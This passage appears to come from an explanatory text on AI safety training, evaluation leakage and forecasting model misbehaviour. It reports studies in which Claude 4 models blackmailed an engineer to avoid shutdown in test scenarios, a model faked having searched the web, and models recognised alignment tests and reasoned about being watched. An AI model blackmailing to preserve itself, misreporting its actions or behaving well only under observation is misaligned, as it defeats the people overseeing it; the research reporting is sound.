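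In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic give the most detailed account of a coverage gap in a commercial model. They studied why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models did this in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, had a strong goal and came across an unethical way to achieve it. Their safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

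The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or other training might have generalised badly. The third possibility was a gap in the safety training, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Better safety data reduced the behaviour, and further reinforcement learning did not bring it back. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safe behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. Together, these results make the gap the most plausible explanation, although a remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem.

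The obvious fix was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. They then measured the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
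|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good actions | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, good actions with better reasoning | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The plain demonstrations helped surprisingly little. Every transcript showed the model declining an option very similar to the one in the test, yet about two thirds of the misaligned behaviour remained.

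To get the better responses, the researchers added instructions when generating them, such as to think about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. They removed those instructions before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without them. The model made the right choice in both datasets, but in the second it more often explained the choice in terms of its values instead of simply getting on with the task. It gave this reasoning in the visible response, since the data contained no hidden reasoning.

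### Why 3 million tokens of advice matched 85 million near the test

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. For example, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight asks what to do. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to replace it. These chats are much further from the test on the four-dimension table than the near-test scenarios, yet 3 million tokens of the chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of those scenarios.

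Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, which applies whether the model is advising or acting. A demonstration in which the model doesn't blackmail an engineer is consistent with many rules, including a narrow one against blackmail. An explanation of why someone shouldn't get around legitimate oversight excludes more of the bad options.

An ablation in the paper supports this. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. So training on chats about ethical dilemmas did little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers.

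This also complicates the comparison of 3 million tokens with 85 million, because the near-test answers came from added instructions and filtering, without the rewriting step. Some of the 28-fold reduction in tokens may therefore come from better answers rather than from the change of setting. Separating the two effects would require rewriting the near-test answers in the same way.

### Why training near the test did little elsewhere

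Near-test training lowered the test score for misalignment but did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures, which came from an automated assessment of many other situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the overall measure in that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern after Anthropic trained it on near-test scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.)

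Safety training can eliminate misbehavior on a test while barely reducing it overall. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 22% of all situations that tempt it to, and situations like the test make up 2% of these. If training fixes the agent's behavior only in that 2%, its misbehavior rate on the test falls from 22% to zero, but its overall rate falls only to $0.98 \times 22\% \approx 21.6\%$. The test no longer represents tempting situations in general, because it covers only the kind that training fixed.

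This is worse than wasted effort, because the developer has lost a working test for the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting past a refusal, since the developer wants to fix only that fault.

Some ways of broadening safety training take little effort. The researchers took existing safety chats and left the users' harmful requests unchanged, but added varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed, so that the inputs looked a little more like an agent's. Mixing these chats into the training made scores on the agentic tests improve faster, by a small but significant amount.

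All of this evidence comes from Anthropic testing its own models, mostly small and medium ones. The researchers say that they don't fully understand why several of the methods work and that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Still, the finding that training on data similar to the test did little to improve held-out measures is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on a method Anthropic had used in production.

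### Documents that explain the rules

Developers can also train a model on documents about good behaviour before the usual post-training, to try to change its default behaviour in situations that safety training doesn't cover. When Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AI systems, the blackmail rate in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate set of runs, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

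In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that chat-based safety training can carry over to agents. They first trained models on documents explaining a specification of intended behaviour, then on single-turn chats that followed it. The rate of misaligned behaviour in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither the documents nor the chats alone brought the rate close to these levels.

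Their explanation is that demonstrations don't fully specify the intended lesson. In a toy experiment, they trained two copies of a model on the same chats, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were identical, so the documents must have determined what each copy learned from the chats.

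The specification behind the agentic result gave guidance on self-preservation and on protecting one's goals, which are the motives that the tests probe. The documents were therefore close to the tests in subject, even though the chats were far from them in format. A company whose agent could misbehave in other ways, such as by hiding a failed payment, can't assume the same benefit. With enough chats that included written reasoning, one of the models also came close to zero without the documents, so the tests were too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

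OpenAI tested a similar idea and got a negative result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, the second on the same number in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar problems.

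On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies of the model scored in the expected order. On chat tests, which were less similar, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In agentic tests, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less, and further reinforcement learning mattered more.

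The three studies conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and Li and colleagues also found that documents alone were not enough. OpenAI's documents described AI systems choosing one action over another in fictional scenarios, whereas the other two groups' documents also explained principles. Some disagreement remains, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a large drop in blackmail with only a little general chat training after the documents. Blackmail may respond to such documents more than other behaviour does, since it was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's "good" documents beat the "bad" ones. OpenAI's researchers suggest that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

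### Why safety may transfer less well than skill

Better data may not be enough if safe behaviour is inherently harder to transfer between tasks. For example, if a drone flies to a target and ignores obstacles, moving the target by a metre changes its route only slightly. If the drone has to avoid a restricted block in between, the same change can switch the best route from the left side of the block to the right. A learner trained on a few targets can easily predict the direct routes to new ones, but it may choose the wrong side of the block.

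Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, make this precise with the Lipschitz constant. Let $K(\theta)$ be the right way to act for task $\theta$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|K(\theta) - K(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for every pair of tasks. It limits how sharply the right behaviour can change as the task changes. If the nearest training task is a distance $d$ away, copying the behaviour for that task gives an error of at most $Ld$. To keep the same guarantee when $L$ is five times as large, the training tasks have to be five times as close together. For targets in three-dimensional space, that takes about $5^3 = 125$ times as many.

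Their theorem concerns a linear system, a standard model in control theory. The task specifies which deviations are costly. An ordinary controller minimises the expected cost under random noise, while a safe one minimises the cost of the worst disturbance within a fixed limit. Under some technical conditions,

$$L_{\text{safe}} \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\; L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

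Here $A$ describes how much of the system's state carries over to the next step, $B$ describes the effect of actions, and $R$ describes their cost. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well these three are aligned. If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the factor in front of $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is $1/(6\|A\|)$. With $\|A\| = 0.01$, the safe controller's constant must be at least about 17 times as large as the ordinary one's. With $\|A\| = 0.2$, the factor is 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that safe control is more sensitive to the task. But in simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger for safe control, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

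The theory assumes that the learner has copied its teacher perfectly on every training task. The difficulty therefore comes from the gaps between tasks, and more training on the same tasks wouldn't remove it.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) to different targets. In another, a language model with 1 billion parameters did customer-management tasks, such as creating an account, in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without instructions to meet safety requirements such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how far the students' behaviour was, on average, from their own teacher's, so the numbers are comparable only within each experiment.

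| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids restricted areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer management | Follows safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On new tasks, the quadcopter students of safe teachers had about six to eight times the error of the student whose teacher ignored safety. For the language model, the ratio was only 1.5. The language model experiment is the closest to the invoice agent, so the quadcopter results probably overstate the problem for language models.

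These results don't measure accidents, and an agent that copies a careful teacher poorly might still do less harm than one that copies a careless teacher perfectly. The experiments also cover only imitation, so they can't show whether an agent would learn safety better by practising in an environment. In practice, the results are useful as a warning against a common inference. An agent's competence on new tasks is weak evidence that it completes them safely, so the deployer has to check the two separately.

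Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relation between them. Teaching a model the reasons for a rule might do this, since "get approval before an irreversible payment" stays the same for every supplier while the safe sequence of actions changes. That would fit Anthropic's results with advice, but nobody has tested the connection.

### Whether safety training survives later training

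Even safety training that covers the model's job may not last through later training. A company may fine-tune its agent to be more helpful, and earlier research on chat models found that even harmless further training can weaken refusals. Plaut (2026) got a more encouraging result for agents in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*.

The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg before extra safety training, but asked the user to confirm the dose afterward.

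Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, then on helpfulness, and calculated how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score after each kind of training. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the gain, and 1 that it had left the gain untouched. The average was 0.84, and the values for individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

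This is good news about durability, but it doesn't test whether chat-based safety training carries over to agents, because Plaut's safety training was itself agentic and its training and test tasks came from the same benchmark. Other results in the study suggest that it may not. All 19 open models that Plaut tested, including the four above, scored poorly on safety before the extra training and usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers' safety training apparently hadn't prepared them for legitimate requests with a missing detail.

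The 84% may also partly reflect weak helpfulness training, though Plaut doubts this and has not ruled it out. The safer models were generally less helpful. Even training on both goals didn't produce a model that was clearly better at both, although the training data contained examples of doing both. A company that sees its agent ask too many questions will be tempted to train it to be somewhat less cautious.

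### Coverage gaps and time gaps

Safety training can miss a situation for two reasons. In a coverage gap, the situation already existed but the developer left it out, perhaps because it was rare, private or hard to grade. Claude 4's failures were a coverage gap, since the developers could have included tool use in its safety training. In a time gap, the situation arose only after the developer had collected the data. For example, this year's training can't include a type of invoice fraud that criminals invent next spring.

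| | Coverage gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Example for the invoice agent | Suppliers' emails that ask for a change of bank details were common, but the safety training had none | A new payment service lets the agent send money that nobody can recall |
| When failures can begin | On the first day of use | When the world or the software changes |
| What would close it | More varied situations, or reasons that apply across them | More recent situations |

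The distinction matters because a developer can seem to be making progress while using the wrong remedy. Retraining every month on recent chats keeps the time gap small, but the safety training may still include no examples with a payment tool. A very broad set of agentic scenarios can close most coverage gaps at release but later become outdated.

An agent may mishandle a type of case because its safety training didn't cover that type well or because something has changed since training. A deployer can often tell which by running the agent on old and new cases of that type. Suppose it mishandles 8% of this month's requests to change bank details. If it also mishandles 8% of such requests from before its training, the training probably didn't cover them well. If it mishandles only 1% of the old ones, something has changed since. Comparing all old cases with all new ones could be misleading,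 because the mix of types may also have changed.

Some events, such as moving an agent to a scaffold released after the model, can create both kinds of gap at once. The situation is new, and it may also differ from the safety training in every row of the four-dimension table. If the developer retrains after each failure but adds only scenarios that closely resemble the latest one, the model may learn to handle those and little else, as it did with near-test training. A model that can recognise tests might even learn which situations are in the training set and behave well only in those. Developers should therefore hold out some kinds of situation, as well as some individual cases, from each round of retraining to check whether the improvement extends beyond the examples that prompted it.

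## Testing before release on data that resemble deployment

Holding out entire types of situations is good practice for any test, not only for safety training. A test score predicts deployment error if the test cases are new to the model in the same way that deployment cases will be. A random split doesn't ensure this because it can put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, as in the earlier hospital example.

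### Splitting by what will be new

The order of these steps matters:

1. Decide what will be new in deployment, such as the patient, the site, the user or the month.
2. Put all the records from each such unit on one side of the split, before processing the data in any other way.
3. Look for near-duplicates that still lie on both sides, and delete the training copies.
4. Tune the model on a validation set split in the same way, and use the test set once.
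5. Report results for each subgroup as well as the average, with the number of units behind each figure.

The first step determines what the score will forecast:

| New in deployment | What to hold out | What the score forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All records of some patients | Error on the next patients at the same hospitals |
| Site | All records from some hospitals | Error at a hospital that supplied no training data |
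| User | All requests from some users | Error for people who start using the system |
| Month | Everything after a cut-off date | Error in the period soon after training |

A tool that will be used in new hospitals next year needs to be tested on hospitals that aren't in the training data, with records from after the training period. But a train-test split can also be too strict. Most invoices come from suppliers who have sent invoices before, so testing an invoice reader only on new suppliers would overstate its error. Suppose its error rate is 1% for known suppliers and 8% for new ones. If a tenth of next year's invoices come from new suppliers, the expected error rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%$. To calculate this, the company has to measure the error for each group separately.

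The data have to be split into training and test sets before other processing, because processing can leak information between the sets. For example, developers often balance a dataset by copying the records of ill patients. If they do this before the split, copies of the same record end up in both sets. Using the whole dataset to choose the most predictive inputs has a similar effect, because the test cases then influence the model's design.

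When an example appears in both the training and test sets, deleting the training copy leaves the test set unchanged. Common cases are the most likely to have duplicates, so deleting the test copies instead would leave the test set with too large a share of unusual cases.

Subgroup results are needed because a good average can hide poor performance on one group or one narrow task. They also help predict the overall error rate when the mix of cases changes. The specialist clinic in the first example could have predicted its 17% error rate from the separate rates for easy and hard cases and its own share of each. Results for small groups need a warning, because zero errors among 30 patients is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

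### Ten articles about one event

Suppose a dataset has ten nearly identical news articles about each of 1,000 company announcements. The task is to predict whether the company's share price rose the next day. A useless model could memorise the outcome of each announcement and guess for any other.

A random split puts 80% of the articles in training. A test article is about an unfamiliar announcement only if the other nine articles also landed in the test set, which has a probability of

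$$0.2^9 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}.$$

So almost all 2,000 test articles have a near-copy in training, and the model scores about 100%, but on next month's announcements it scores 50% if prices rise as often as they fall. A larger test set barely helps, because even with half the articles held out, only about one test article in 512 covers an announcement that has no articles in the training set.

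Holding out 200 announcements with all their articles would reveal the 50%. The effective sample size would then be closer to 200 than 2,000. Holding out whole announcements is easy if someone recorded which announcement each article covers. Without that record, a filter for identical text would catch articles that newspapers copied word for word but miss the ones they rewrote.

### Leakage in published research

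Researchers call this problem leakage. It occurs when the way they collected, sampled or processed the data lets the model do better in the test than it will on the cases of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only papers that found errors. But it was clearly widespread in some fields, such as law, where one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 studies.

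Leakage can change a study's conclusion as well as its score. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All of those papers had leakage, and after correction the complex models were no longer substantively better.

Even a careful split between training and test data can leave some kinds of leakage. One model for predicting high blood pressure used the patient's blood pressure drugs as an input. Those patients already had the diagnosis, so the model would not help find new cases. Someone who knows the task therefore has to check that each input will be available when the model makes its prediction. Excluding cases can also make a test easier than deployment. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

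### Test questions in the training data of language models

A company that deploys a general-purpose model can usually choose only the test data, since the developer has already chosen the training data. The training data can easily include public test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists ways this happens, including through copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and fine-tuning sets that contain similar questions. Some developers also include test questions deliberately. Even restricted benchmarks can enter the training data indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's answers, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

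*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of this in base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

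The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, but it can also be too lenient because a model can benefit from having seen a question without reproducing it word for word. Still, a deployer who had chosen ERNIE for its lead would have had little reason to trust that lead.

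Agents can also reveal leakage by stating rules that exist only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this while working on 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. In a music task, when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the task never mentioned them.

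Reworded copies are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found that 76% of the problems in a test from the programming site CodeForces, and all of the problems in MBPP, a simpler test, had at least one training item that posed or solved essentially the same problem. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

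They also found that splitting a benchmark in half doesn't solve the problem. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. At a more realistic rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, although the benchmark paired with MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that a small gain might not have shown. The model had apparently learned something about MuSR's kind of question that was of little use elsewhere. So even if a model has trained on only half of a benchmark, its score on the other half may overstate how well it will do the deployer's job.

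*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure more directly. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options, where the right option depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the question. One copy of each model trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy trained on the rest, so every task had a score with exposure and one without. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of about 25%. The gain was about the same after the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after their structure was changed. These figures can't be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, because training repeated each fact many times and a capable model can often solve real questions without having seen them.

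A common check for leakage is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. Singh's gains survived rewording, so a stable score doesn't rule out leakage. A drop doesn't prove it either, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models also often fail the original wording and then succeed on a paraphrase. A safer test uses cases that could not have been in the training data, such as the company's unpublished invoices from after the training cutoff.

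### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

A company that already runs an earlier model has an even better source of test cases in its own traffic. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for using it to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random, after removing identifying details. Keep each one up to a randomly chosen user message and discard the rest.
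2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Audit these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In the third step, an automated system looks for new problems. The researchers say it would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out. A model doing this uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They established this only after the release, and for a single, fairly common misbehaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find others.

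The final step is unusual for a safety test because it checks the forecast against real outcomes, which can show that it was wrong. OpenAI tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed the use of their data. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The results therefore don't directly cover a company's invoice agent, although the company could apply the same method to its own emails.

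### The forecasts compared with simpler methods

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They also compared it with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 correct (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
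| Direction of change, all changes | 20 of 27 correct (74%) | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 categories | Unchanged rates: 9 of 20 |

The first three rows cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, because Challenging Prompts did not exist for the other categories. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts, 92% to 54%, comes from five cases, three of which involve extremism. None of the models gave extremist replies to the Challenging Prompts, so those prompts predicted no change each time. The simulation did better on extremism because its very large random sample could detect rates of about one in 100,000.

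The simulation did less well when compared with assuming that rates would not change. It was better in slightly more than half the categories, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This pattern is of limited help because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

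The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, any method that ranks the kinds of misbehaviour correctly will get a high correlation, because some are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5.

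Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the real rates. They corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat their method's advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed. They reported all of this, including the corrections that made their method look worse.

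The simulation is still useful because it can predict that a rate will change, which the assumption of unchanged rates cannot do. A sensible developer would use both and investigate wherever their predictions differ.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed after the sample, or because the test environment didn't work like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a third measurement after release, in which GPT-5.4 completed conversations from its own deployment but still inside the test environment. If $\hat r$ is the forecast, $s$ this third rate and $r$ the real rate, then

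$$\frac{r}{\hat r} = \underbrace{\frac{s}{\hat r}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r}{s}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

Errors from changed conversations and from an imperfect test environment can partly cancel. For the largest errors, the environment mattered more. With a perfect environment, changed conversations would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

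This result is encouraging for anyone building such a test, since engineers can improve an environment but can't stop users from changing. Conversations do keep changing, though, and in the typical category the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

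The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how a new model's replies would change what users write next, as in the feedback loops described earlier. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those experiments used chats, not agents.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to test this way because their results depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each tool call.

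They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The model that simulated the tools could look at the original session and a database of past tool results. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and had read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of these resources. When the simulating model had all of them, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

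A more careful judge might still notice differences, and a realistic transcript doesn't guarantee a realistic rate of misbehaviour. But the researchers also compared the rates directly for GPT-5.4 and found that the rates in simulated sessions were similar to the real ones.

The company with the invoice agent could run a simpler version of this by replaying last month's emails to the new agent, with a copy of the company's accounts and a payment tool that records each transfer without sending it. The copy should start from the balances and approvals that existed when each email arrived. Otherwise the agent might find an invoice already marked as paid, and the company would learn little about whether the agent pays correctly.

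### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

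Testing on WildChat is accurate enough for a rough outside check on a developer's claims. Because the conversations came from users of older OpenAI models, it may work less well for other companies' models and is probably not very informative about agents. The drop in accuracy compared with testing on current traffic also shows roughly how much an outdated sample matters, though WildChat differs from current traffic in more than its age.

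### When a model can recognise the test

A test can contain the right tasks and still differ from deployment because it looks like a test. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes how Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions under laboratory conditions but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators had accurate laboratory measurements, but they needed to know how much the cars emitted on the road.

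Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test or from real use:

| Source of the transcript | Share classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real traffic | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". OpenAI's private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones, so keeping a test secret can prevent leakage without making the test realistic.

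This is a covariate shift, because the share of inputs that look like a test falls from nearly 100% to about 5%. It does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. But suppose an agent breaks a payment rule in 0.1% of cases that look like tests and in 2% of the others. A conventional test gives 0.1%, while the rate in deployment is

$$0.05 \times 0.1\% + 0.95 \times 2\% \approx 1.9\%,$$

which is 19 times as high.

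The detector's figures show that tests can be recognised, not that recognising them changes a model's behaviour. The detector was also told to look for tests, whereas a model doing an ordinary task is not. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 27% of runs on tests for scheming, but in none of the runs on capability tests such as mathematics. The rate in real traffic was 0.018%. The problem is therefore probably most serious for tests of whether a model behaves well, where a false result could also do the most harm.

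Training can make such reasoning more common. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% of alignment-test runs while the o3 model was being trained to be more capable, although that training included no alignment tests. If a model behaves well only when its input suggests that someone is watching, good test results won't carry over to situations without such cues. Reasoning about grading or oversight was rare in deployment, appearing in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies after manual review.

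Simulated deployment avoids most of these signs because the conversations are real. A company can check its own test the same way, by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model can, its explanation may show what to fix in the test.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs independently with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ conversations is

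$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test on a sample of one million has only a $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%, chance of finding it.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 million conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |
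| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so if a million test conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. A service with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to about 30 failures a day.

The calculation assumes that the audit detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6 per million. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If failures depend on the user, and the million conversations come from 10,000 users, finding no failures shows only that at most about 3 in 10,000 users are affected.

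OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was much less strict. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. A kind is almost certain to appear ten times only if its expected count is about 20, or 1 in 35,000 conversations. Finding nothing new was therefore only weak evidence against rarer kinds.

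Testers can find rare failures with fewer conversations if they know where failures are likely. Suppose a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only when someone asks to change bank details, and such requests make up 1% of traffic. The failure then occurs once in 100,000 of those requests, so a sample of a million of them would contain about ten failures. Reweighting by the 1% share gives the rate for all traffic. This method doesn't help find failures in situations nobody thought to test, or failures that depend on abilities that weren't needed in old conversations.

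Adversarial tests are still necessary because they show whether a failure is possible, whereas a random sample estimates how often it happens. As Gal notes, someone who tried harder might find worse failures, so the harm testers cause is only a lower limit on the harm an attacker could cause.

The invoice company has far less traffic than OpenAI. It can test the agent on 300 cases, which is enough to claim fewer than 1% mistakes if the agent gets them all right. To claim fewer than one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 payments without a mistake, which would take two and a half years at 10,000 payments a month. It can't wait that long, so it will have to start with a limit on how much the agent can pay without approval and keep checking the payments after release.

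## Detecting a shift in a running system

Once the invoice agent is in use, a monitor can do part of the checking by comparing recent cases with earlier ones and raising an alarm when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone has to choose the reference data, the window of recent cases, the signal to watch, the statistical test and the alarm threshold, in roughly that order, because a good test can't make up for poorly chosen data.

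### What to compare with what

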